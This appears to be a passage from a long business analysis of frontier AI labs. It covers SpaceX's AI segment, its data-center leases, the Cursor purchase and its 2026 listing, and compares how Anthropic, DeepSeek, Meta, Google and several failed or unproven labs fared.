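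Morningstar goes further and argues that if Grok were SpaceX's real advantage, Anthropic would be the last company renting the servers that train Grok. This is less convincing, because Google also sells computing power to Anthropic while competing with it through Gemini, and that is not generally seen as proof that Gemini has failed. The lease shows that Anthropic values SpaceX's data centers, but it is weak evidence of how good Grok is.

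Renting out capacity can also be read as a sensible hedge that pays for Grok 5. xAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 after Anthropic began renting capacity, so the lease did not stop it from training better models. Musk told analysts to expect perhaps 10% of SpaceX's compute to go to training Grok. Ten percent of the 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX had in June is 140 megawatts, about as much power as the first 100,000 chips in Memphis needed, and newer chips do more work per watt. Musk expects SpaceX to have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027. At 10 gigawatts, the same share would give Grok 1 gigawatt, which xAI could hardly have afforded without tenants.

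But the leases do not yet pay for all this. In the third quarter, the segment's capital spending was more than twice its revenue, so most of the money for new chips had to come from shareholders, lenders and Starlink. The leases do cover much of the cost of running the existing data centers, including whatever xAI spends on training Grok.

The rescue reading better fits what happened up to May 2026. Musk built the first Memphis site to train Grok, and SpaceX found tenants after Grok had failed to attract enough users to fill it. Renting has since become part of the plan, and Musk expects Grok's share of the compute to shrink as SpaceX builds more. The leases have greatly increased what backers could recover if Grok fails, which lowers the odds of success they need to break even. But the leases are not evidence for the original bet, that a late entrant can build a leading model and sell it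 at a profit.

### The Cursor purchase

SpaceX agreed in the second quarter of 2026 to buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60 billion, and completed the purchase in August. The price was about twice Anysphere's valuation in November 2025, and more than xAI had ever raised from outside investors and lenders (about $42 billion).

Cursor brought xAI paying customers among programmers, a sales team that deals with large companies, and the records of coding work that had helped train Grok 4.5, none of which xAI could have gained by adding chips. SpaceX can also make Grok the default or cheapest choice in Cursor, much as X puts Grok in front of its readers. It is hard to judge whether this justifies $60 billion, because the published results do not separate Cursor's revenue from lease revenue.

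The purchase also created a problem with suppliers. Cursor had grown by letting programmers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and those companies were now supplying a competitor. In August, OpenAI decided to withhold its models, alleging contract violations. It also had a practical reason to do so, because xAI had already distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and Cursor handles a large volume of their answers.

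OpenAI ended the restriction on December 2. Cutting off Cursor also cost OpenAI sales and left more of Cursor's users to rivals. The reversal solves Cursor's immediate problem, but a business choosing a coding tool now has reason to worry that a supplier could withdraw again. Anthropic is in a more delicate position because it rents so much computing power from SpaceX. If Anthropic withheld Claude from Cursor, SpaceX could give notice on the lease, though SpaceX would then lose its largest known tenant.

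### The listing

SpaceX went public on June 12, 2026, at $135 a share. Its initial public offering raised $85.7 billion, the largest amount ever and about twice what xAI had raised on its own. About 85% of SpaceX's capital spending in the second and third quarters of 2026 went to the AI business.

The prospectus presented SpaceX mainly as an AI company. It estimated the total market for SpaceX's products at $28.5 trillion, of which AI made up $26.5 trillion, or 93%. Business software and services accounted for $22.7 trillion of the AI market, compared with $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure, where xAI has done best. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) described this as a plan to take business from established AI companies.

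A figure like this estimates what all companies together might one day sell, so it is almost no guide to what SpaceX will earn. $26.5 trillion is not far below the annual output of the American economy, and about 8,000 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. The prospectus warns investors not to give such estimates undue weight. Cory Johnson, a strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, said the listing was about "hopes and dreams and not the nuts and bolts of the business", according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026).

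The share price has since risen and fallen several times. The shares opened at $150, and a later Google summary listed a high of $225.64 and a low of $104.83. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported that they closed at $125.33 on August 4, just before the first quarterly results. They fell again after those results but rose sharply after the next ones in October, according to Wheatley's *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (2026).

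### Who has gained, and who could still lose

People who owned xAI before it merged with X have done well on paper. The March 2025 merger valued the two companies at a combined $113 billion, and SpaceX paid $250 billion in shares for them about ten months later. After allowing for the shares xAI sold in between, the earlier owners' stakes had roughly doubled in value. Those who invested in 2023 or 2024 should have gained much more, because they bought at lower valuations.

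The owners of X may have benefited most from the mergers. Musk and his partners bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, borrowing about $13 billion and putting in a little over $30 billion themselves. The merger with xAI valued their stake at $33 billion, and they then shared in xAI's rise in value. X's advertising business alone would probably not have given them that return.

The stock market is a better test of value than prices set between Musk's own companies. At the February 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, SpaceX was worth about $100 a share, judging by later share counts. In mid-October the price was around $146. I calculated that price from Gerut (2026), *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, which estimates what it would cost Musk to give every American child one share. SpaceX's existing shareholders and the former owners of xAI had therefore gained roughly 40%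 since the merger. Buyers at the offer price were up 8%, and buyers at the opening of trading had lost a little.

No one can say how much of the gain came from AI. Starlink's segment had operating income of $2.37 billion in the third quarter, more than five times as much as the AI segment. SpaceX might have been worth nearly as much without xAI, or even more, since it would have avoided xAI's losses and a large part of its spending. But the AI segment supplied more than half of SpaceX's revenue that quarter and was growing much faster than Starlink.

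That growth is becoming more expensive. In August Johnsen said capital spending in each of the next two quarters would be close to the second quarter's $18.4 billion. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that in October he raised the fourth-quarter forecast to $35–40 billion. This would bring the total for 2026 to about $85 billion. Gerut says analysts expected about $70 billion before the announcement. Those analysts also expected SpaceX's debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

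At the end of September SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash, not counting securities it could sell, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). That would cover the fourth quarter's planned spending but leave little for the following quarter. SpaceX can borrow more or sell more shares, but it will get good terms only while investors believe in the AI business.

In August Musk said that SpaceX would reach an annual revenue rate of $100 billion in December, and that this was "not a question mark". That would take about $8.3 billion of revenue in that month, $3.4 billion more than the monthly average in the third quarter. Google's lease and the contracts signed in July should add up to $2 billion a month. The remaining $1.4 billion, roughly, would have to come from new tenants, Starlink, Cursor and Grok.

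Even if SpaceX reaches the target, a high rate for one month is worth less when a large customer can leave in 90 days. The AI industry also has to find enough paying customers. EconoTimes cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data center owners will need $8.5 trillion through 2030, while AI-linked revenue will be at most $3.6 trillion. If that is roughly right, some of SpaceX's tenants won't be able to keep paying today's prices.

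Shareholders and lenders would bear most of the losses from a collapse in rents. The early backers of xAI and X are exposed too, because SpaceX paid them in shares. Gerut reports that Musk cannot sell any of his shares until 2027. Tesla's shareholders may also become exposed, since SpaceX disclosed in October that it was considering combining with Tesla.

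## Which other new labs reached the frontier?

Anthropic, SpaceX's largest known tenant, also challenges OpenAI and has so far done better than xAI. In mid-November 2026 it had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and its third-quarter revenue was more than double that of SpaceX's AI segment. DeepSeek, Meta and Google also reached the frontier or came close after a late or failed start.

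### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. The founders had already built GPT-3, the best language model of its day. Tom Brown had been lead author of the paper that introduced it, and Jared Kaplan had led work on scaling laws, which predict how a model's errors shrink as its developer adds compute, data and parameters.

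Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. Most of the second sum came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its executives, and FTX went bankrupt that November. Anthropic then turned to the big cloud companies. Amazon had committed $8 billion by November 2024, and Google about $3 billion by early 2025. Anthropic spent much of this money renting their data centers, so it could train competitive models without first building anything like Colossus. But it came to depend on two suppliers, one of which sells a rival model. Google's stake carried no votes, so the founders kept control.

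Anthropic's reason for competing resembles the one Altman gave Musk in 2015. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 statement, the company argued that very powerful AI might arrive soon regardless of what Anthropic did, and that safety-minded people should be among those building it. It added that some dangers, such as a model that deceives its overseers, may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. Amodei also hoped for a "race to the top", in which other labs would copy a successful company's safety practices.

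The argument about research is stronger than any Musk gave in 2023, because outsiders can check whether the research happens, and Anthropic has published a good deal of it. But a lab can study a frontier model without selling it.

Critics say that Anthropic sped up the race it was worried about. It had a working version of Claude in spring 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a rush. Even so, according to The Atlantic's 2023 account of OpenAI's leadership crisis, rumors that Anthropic was developing a chatbot helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to release ChatGPT that November. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up AI progress. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus, which overtook GPT-4 on LMArena. By then TechCrunch had reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026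 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

Anthropic replies that others would have built these systems anyway, and that a lab without frontier models has little influence over how companies and governments handle them. It can point to the safety framework it published in September 2023, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones within eight months. In November 2026 it also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The first argument is convincing for chatbots, because OpenAI had all the parts of ChatGPT before it heard the rumors, but less so for coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets a model edit and run software by itself, in February 2025, and OpenAI and Google released similar tools within four months. They would probably have built them without Anthropic, but perhaps not as soon.

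Coding was also the center of Anthropic's business plan. It suits reinforcement learning and uses a lot of paid computing, and good coding models help the lab with its own research. Anthropic largely left the mass market to others. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that only 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. But businesses supplied more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and over 1,000 of them were each spending more than $1 million a year.

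This plan has produced rapid growth. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, or current sales projected over a full year, was $4 billion in July 2025 and passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that run-rate revenue was $81 billion by the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month, and that 11,900 customers were paying more than $100,000 a year. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI (3)* (2026).

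Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing on October 26. It told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion and that it was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). A headline on 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an operating loss of $567 million. Both can be true because adjusted results usually leave out costs such as employees' share awards. By either measure, Anthropic roughly broke even on sales twelve times those of a year earlier.

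The danger for Anthropic's investors is how much the company has promised to spend. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds Anthropic's annual revenue at its October rate. The company therefore has to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered, but it warned in the filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026).

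Its lead in quality is narrow. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra behind Claude Fable 5.2. About a week later, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on their own set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. They found Astra bad at software engineering and Fable smart but expensive.

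### DeepSeek and the other Chinese labs

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. He had made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that traded by computer. High-Flyer paid for the new lab and had bought about 10,000 NVIDIA chips before American export controls began in 2022. Liang hired many recent graduates of Chinese universities and few people with experience at American labs. He had no outside investors and little interest in products.

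DeepSeek had to get more out of each chip than its American rivals did. Its V3 model of December 2024 is a mixture of experts, which means that the network contains many separate blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations in a training run is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters that process each token and D is the number of tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so C was about 3.3 trillion trillion, less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1 put 15.6 trillion tokens through all 405 billion of its parameters, which comes to about 38 trillion trillion. V3 used less than a tenth as much compute and beat Llama 3.1 on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek ran.

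DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and are faster to process. It compressed the data a model stores about earlier parts of a conversation, so each chip could serve more users. The NVIDIA chips it could legally buy exchanged data more slowly than those sold in America, and its engineers rewrote the training software so the chips kept calculating while they waited for data.

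DeepSeek's paper on V3 put the training cost at $5.576 million, which newspapers soon reported as the price of matching OpenAI. The figure assumes a rent of $2 an hour for 2.788 million chip-hours and covers one successful run of about two months on 2,048 chips. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, as the paper notes, and also salaries and the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Amodei wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older and in his view better model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He had an interest in playing down a rival, but comparing two training runs is fairer than comparing one run with another company's whole budget. By his figures, DeepSeek trained its model for much less money, but not for a hundredth of the cost.

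R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, came out on January 20, 2025, four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1. DeepSeek gave the model difficult problems with answers a computer could check, had it try each one several times, and scored every attempt against the others. An attempt with reward r gets the score

A = (r − m) / s,

where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the right ones. Earlier methods needed a second large model to judge how well the first was doing, and this one doesn't. In an experimental version that learned from this kind of practice alone, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek later put the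 extra cost of R1 at $294,000, which again covers only the training runs.

R1's release had a bigger effect than any other challenger's. DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart, and on January 27 NVIDIA lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors feared that efficient labs would need fewer chips. But the leading labs kept buying more every year, since a method that gets more out of each chip also makes a large cluster more valuable. R1's more lasting effect came from DeepSeek publishing both the method and the model.

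DeepSeek and other Chinese labs built on each other's work. According to *两个广东人的五次撞车，撞出最强开源双雄的底气？* (董, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 are scaled-up versions of V3's design, while DeepSeek's January 2026 papers drew heavily on Moonshot's published research. By summer, these labs were near the frontier. In June, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5.2, the first Chinese model to rank in the world's top three on a major benchmark, according to *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026). In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost ($0.94 a task against $2.75), as measured by Artificial Analysis (2026).

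White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Moonshot may well have trained on Claude's answers, but Fable 5 had been on sale for six weeks at most when K3 appeared, and pretraining a model with about 3 trillion parameters takes longer than that. Distilling Fable 5 could have improved the last stages of K3's training but could hardly account for the whole model.

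The Chinese labs looked much weaker in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index. The gap between the best closed model and the best Chinese one grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46, and the best DeepSeek and Zhipu models each had 32. The old tests probably understated the gap, because 60% of the new index relies on private questions or answers, where open models tend to lag further. Kimi still ranked first on one public test of computer terminal work, but it scored about half as high as the leaders on scientific research tasks.

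Money is a more serious problem for these companies. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) puts the combined annual revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Giving models away helped the three win users and learn from one another, but it left them with little to charge for. They now depend on investors, as xAI did. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in the first eight months of 2026. DeepSeek went almost three years without outside money, then raised about as much in its first round, which Liang hoped to spend within six months. In October he was raising at least $12 billion more with Tencent's support, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026). DeepSeek and Zhipu are both building data centers of about a gigawatt, on the scale of Colossus 2, even though DeepSeek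 is the lab best known for efficiency.

### Meta starts again

Meta had run a respected AI laboratory since 2013, and its Llama models were the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024. Llama 4, released in April 2025, badly damaged that reputation. Meta advertised that one of the models, Maverick, ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard, but Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked 32nd. Meta postponed the largest Llama 4 model and never released it.

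Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, decided to buy a new team. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Altman said it had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI groups, and Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's original AI lab, announced soon afterwards that he was leaving.

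The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*), and three more versions followed in five months. In September the strongest version of Muse Spark 1.3, which only Meta's partners could use, was third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). Meta's rise from an embarrassing failure to third place in 17 months is the best evidence against Anthropic's forecast that nobody could catch the leaders of 2025.

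Muse Wonder Full, which Meta released on October 12, did even better at first. It scored 56 on the index, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). Two weeks later the index changed, and Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places on the new version. Google's best model came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full was at least eight points behind the leader. The regular Muse Wonder scored only 44, at $6.95 a task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Meta seems strongest in cheap models. Its small Muse Ember matches Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost.

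Meta also gave up its policy of releasing the weights of its best models. Muse Wonder is closed, and developers pay to use it. Three days after launching it, Meta did release the weights of a smaller model, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Selling its models may now be the harder task. LeMagIT's *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) points out that Meta still has to persuade cloud providers to offer them and the providers' customers to use them. Anthropic has been working on both for years.

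### Google's recovery

Google had more money and AI researchers than any of these challengers, but still started poorly in 2023. Its chatbot, Bard, made a mistake about a space telescope in its first public demonstration, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell almost 8% in a day. Google had two large AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which competed for compute and staff. In April 2023 it merged them under Demis Hassabis. In 2024 it also paid about $2.7 billion for a licensing and hiring deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models.

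A Gemini model first led LMArena in August 2024, about 16 months after Bard opened to users. Google didn't have to find investors, it designs its own AI chips, and it could offer Gemini to billions of people through its search engine and phones. DeepMind lost much of its independence in the process, and Google became slower to publish research that might help competitors.

Even Google has not always stayed near the top. In early September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among labs, followed by xAI, Moonshot, Zhipu and then Google. Ten weeks later Google was back in third place with Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Kan and colleagues call Neon impressively improved but still overrated. A company with Google's resources can survive a few months in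 seventh place, but a start-up that needs another round of funding might not.

### What the successes have in common

The table gives each lab's best early result on a public ranking. The times are only roughly comparable, because they come from two different rankings.

| Lab | Start or restart | First money | Time to reach the front | Standing in October or November 2026 | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
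| Anthropic | Early 2021 | $124 million from investors | 3 years, to first on LMArena | First on the Artificial Analysis index | Early restraint about releases; most of the consumer market |
| xAI | March 2023 | $135 million, then $6 billion | 23 months, to first on LMArena | Fourth lab at best | Independence; nearly half its chips, leased to a rival |
| Google | March 2023 (Bard) | Its own profits | 16 months, to first on LMArena | Third on the index | DeepMind's independence; some openness about research |
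| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Profits of a hedge fund | 18 months, to third on LMArena | 26 points behind the leader | Revenue, and later its freedom from outside investors |
| Meta | June 2025 (new division) | Its own profits | 14 months, to third on the index | At least 8 points behind the leader | Open release of its best models |

All five had thousands of advanced chips early on and a backer willing to pay for years before the models earned much. Four also started with people who had built leading AI systems, either elsewhere or in the same company. The fifth, DeepSeek, is only a partial exception because High-Flyer's engineers already knew how to run a large cluster. These five were chosen because they succeeded, so the factors they share may be necessary without being enough. Plenty of other labs with money and famous researchers have not reached the frontier.

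The labs differ in most other ways. Anthropic rented its computing power, while xAI built its own data centers. Google, Meta and xAI could offer a chatbot to an existing audience, but Anthropic and DeepSeek had none. DeepSeek gave its models away, which Anthropic has never done. DeepSeek got near the frontier without having the most computing power, and xAI failed to stay there even though it did.

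xAI was not slow by these standards. It took less time than Anthropic to reach first place on LMArena, though it had more to copy. The bigger difference is in what happened next. Anthropic found customers who would pay for what its models did best, and their payments and feedback helped it build the next ones. Its founders have also stayed, whereas all 11 of xAI's original researchers left within about three years. One comparison can't separate the effect of stable leadership from that of a good choice of market, and success itself makes people more likely to stay. But xAI had no comparable base of business customers until it bought one with Cursor, more than three years after it began.

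## What happened to the new labs that fell short or are still unproven?

Inflection, Adept, Character.AI, Stability AI and Aleph Alpha started between 2019 and 2022, and by the end of 2024 all five had stopped competing with the largest labs on general-purpose models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the founders of the first three and paid enough for investors to get roughly their money back or better. Stability AI nearly ran out of cash, and Aleph Alpha changed its business.

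| Lab | Money raised | High point | What happened | What backers got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | $1.5 billion | Close to GPT-4 on its own tests, March 2024 | Founders and most staff went to Microsoft, March 2024 | Reportedly 1.1 to 1.5 times their money |
| Adept | $415 million | Third on its own tests of models that handle images and text, January 2024 | Founders and most staff went to Amazon, June 2024 | Roughly their money back |
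| Character.AI | $193 million | Second to ChatGPT in website visits, 2023 | Founders and some researchers went to Google, August 2024 | About 2.5 times the March 2023 share price |
| Stability AI | About $150 million | Leading open image model, 2022 | Rescue by new investors, June 2024 | No payout, and a smaller share of the company |
| Aleph Alpha | About €140 million in shares | About GPT-3's level, 2022–2023 | Gave up the race for general models, 2024 | No payout at the time |

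### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Inflection came closest to the frontier. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with the investor Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan. It raised $225 million that year and $1.3 billion in June 2023 from Microsoft, NVIDIA, Bill Gates and others. It planned a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips. Its main product was Pi, a free chatbot for friendly personal conversation, which had about a million daily users. On March 7, 2024, Inflection announced a model that averaged 94% of GPT-4's scores and, by its own account, used 40% as much compute to train. Twelve days later Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, and most of the 70 employees followed.

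Microsoft reportedly paid about $620 million for a license to Inflection's models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Early investors were to get 1.5 times their money and later ones 1.1 times. Paying everyone at those rates would have taken almost $1.8 billion, nearly three times what Microsoft paid. If the reported multiples are right, much of the payout must have come from money Inflection had raised but not spent, or some investors must have settled for less. Inflection still exists under a new chief executive, Sean White, and sells AI systems to businesses.

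David Luan, a former vice president of engineering at OpenAI, co-founded Adept to build an agent that could operate ordinary office software by clicking and typing as a person does. Two of his co-founders, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, had helped invent the transformer, but both left within about a year. In June 2024 Luan and about two-thirds of the staff moved to Amazon, which reportedly paid about $330 million for a license. That was 80% of what Adept had raised, and its remaining cash probably covered most of the difference. Adept said that continuing to train its own general models would have required a great deal of attention to fundraising. A small team stayed to work on agents for businesses.

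Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI, and about 20 million people a month were soon using it to chat with invented characters. The company never published test scores that would show how good its models were. In August 2024, the two founders and about 30 of its 130 employees went back to Google in a $2.7 billion deal that bought out investors at a valuation of $2.5 billion, up from $1 billion in March 2023. Character.AI then stopped pretraining its own models. It still runs the chat service, using other companies' open-weight models.

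### How a license-and-hire deal works

The large company offers jobs to the founders and the researchers it wants. It also pays the start-up a fee to license its technology, usually nonexclusively, so the start-up can keep using and selling the same models. The start-up passes most of the fee to its shareholders by buying their shares or paying a dividend. It remains an independent company with a new chief executive, its customers, its old name and the employees who received no offer.

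Speed is one reason to hire a start-up's researchers and license its technology instead of buying the company. In the United States, a buyer has to report most acquisitions above a certain size (about $120 million in 2024) and then wait, usually 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. An investigation can take a year, and by then the researchers may have left. Hiring people doesn't have to be reported, and a nonexclusive license generally doesn't either. The large company also avoids taking on products it doesn't want and most of the start-up's legal liabilities, but it can still be sued. Families whose teenage children had died or been harmed after using Character.AI sued Google as well as the start-up, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

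Founders and investors also have reason to agree, because they get paid within weeks and face little risk that a regulator will block the deal after months of uncertainty. Employees who don't get a job offer do worse, because they keep shares in a company that has just lost its best-known researchers.

### What competition authorities decided

In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, because the team, its know-how and a license to Inflection's technology together amounted to a business. It cleared the deal at the first stage of review because it saw no realistic prospect of serious harm to competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of British chatbot use and had struggled to keep its users.

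The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger in substance, but Inflection's sales were too small to trigger an EU review. Seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case anyway. On September 3, 2024, the EU's highest court ruled, in a dispute over the gene-testing companies Illumina and Grail, that the Commission cannot accept such requests from countries that have no power to review the deal themselves. The seven withdrew their requests and the Commission dropped the matter. In November, Germany's cartel office said it would also treat the deal as a merger, but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for German law to apply.

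American authorities have examined several deals between large technology companies and AI start-ups but have announced few conclusions. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission looked into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, and in 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI. None of these inquiries is known to have led to a court case. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Justice Department is now investigating whether NVIDIA structured a licensing deal with the chip start-up Groq to avoid antitrust review. Groq's chief executive and chief operating officer both joined NVIDIA. An NVIDIA spokesman called the deal "the American system working as designed".

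The British decision shows a problem with reviewing these deals one at a time. A lab usually looks for a deal when it is already struggling, so an authority that measures its current market share will nearly always find that the deal removes little competition. But if such deals send most of the talented challengers to three or four large companies, the combined effect could be serious even when each deal is harmless. Stricter review would also make new labs harder to fund, because investors are more willing to back a lab if they can recover something when it fails. In the earlier example of a $20 billion lab, losing that recovery roughly doubled the chance of success its backers needed, to 8%, which many investors would probably still accept.

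### Stability AI and Aleph Alpha

Stability AI, in London, became famous in August 2022 with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Researchers in Munich and at the start-up Runway had helped develop it, and Stability paid for the computing. Two months later Stability raised $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. But its language models never came close to the best, and it had no good way to charge for an image model that anyone could download for free.

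By early 2024 Stability AI reportedly had less than $5 million in quarterly revenue, was losing more than $30 million a quarter, and owed nearly $100 million, mostly for cloud computing. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March. Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion left that month and later founded Black Forest Labs, whose image models soon overtook Stability's. In June a group that included Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, invested $80 million. Suppliers forgave about $100 million of debt and released Stability from about $300 million of future payments. The company now makes image, video and audio tools, largely for media and advertising companies.

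Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, wanted to give Europe a language model of its own. In November 2023 it announced funding of more than $500 million, but only about €110 million of this was payment for shares. Most of the rest consisted of advance orders and of research funding from the foundation of Dieter Schwarz, the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, so the company had much less to spend on training than the announcement suggested. In 2024 its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough to support a business. Aleph Alpha turned to software that helps governments and companies run AI models, including other developers' models. In April 2026 the Canadian lab Cohere announced that it would take over Aleph Alpha, with backing from Schwarz's retail group.

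### The labs that are still unproven

Mistral made a similar offer to European customers and has done much better. Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in April 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks, before they had a product. By February 2024 Mistral was claiming, based on its own tests, that its model ranked second to GPT-4 among models developers could pay to use. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that Mistral's annualized revenue was roughly $312 million two and a half years after its founding.

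Mistral's models have fallen well behind. On the current Artificial Analysis index, Mistral Large 4 scores 26, compared with 46 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the 58 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored in October. But many of Mistral's customers want a supplier outside the United States and China, and they may accept a weaker model if it meets their needs. Mistral could therefore plausibly last as a business even though it isn't a frontier lab.

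Thinking Machines Lab is the best current evidence that a small new lab can still make a competitive open model. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that summer at a $12 billion valuation. Its first product, Tinker, lets developers adapt existing open-weight models. Founders then began to leave, with Andrew Tulloch going to Meta in October 2025 and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returning to OpenAI in January 2026. A third of the team has left, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

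The company still released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion process each token, and was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). By the 6ND rule of thumb, pretraining took about 11 trillion trillion operations, around half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The lab admitted that Inkling was not the best model available and aimed it at companies that want to adapt a model to their own work (Constantin, *Thinking Machines Inkling*, 2026). A later model, Inkling 2 Small, scores 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, within two points of the best models from DeepSeek and Zhipu and ahead of Mistral.

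Investors seem untroubled by the departures. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports that the company was discussing a round of at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. Стаценко puts the planned round at $5 billion. At that valuation, the company would have more than tripled in value while losing a third of its staff. The people who left may have mattered less than outsiders assumed. Investors in 2026 may also be willing to pay a great deal for any lab with a working model and a well-known founder.

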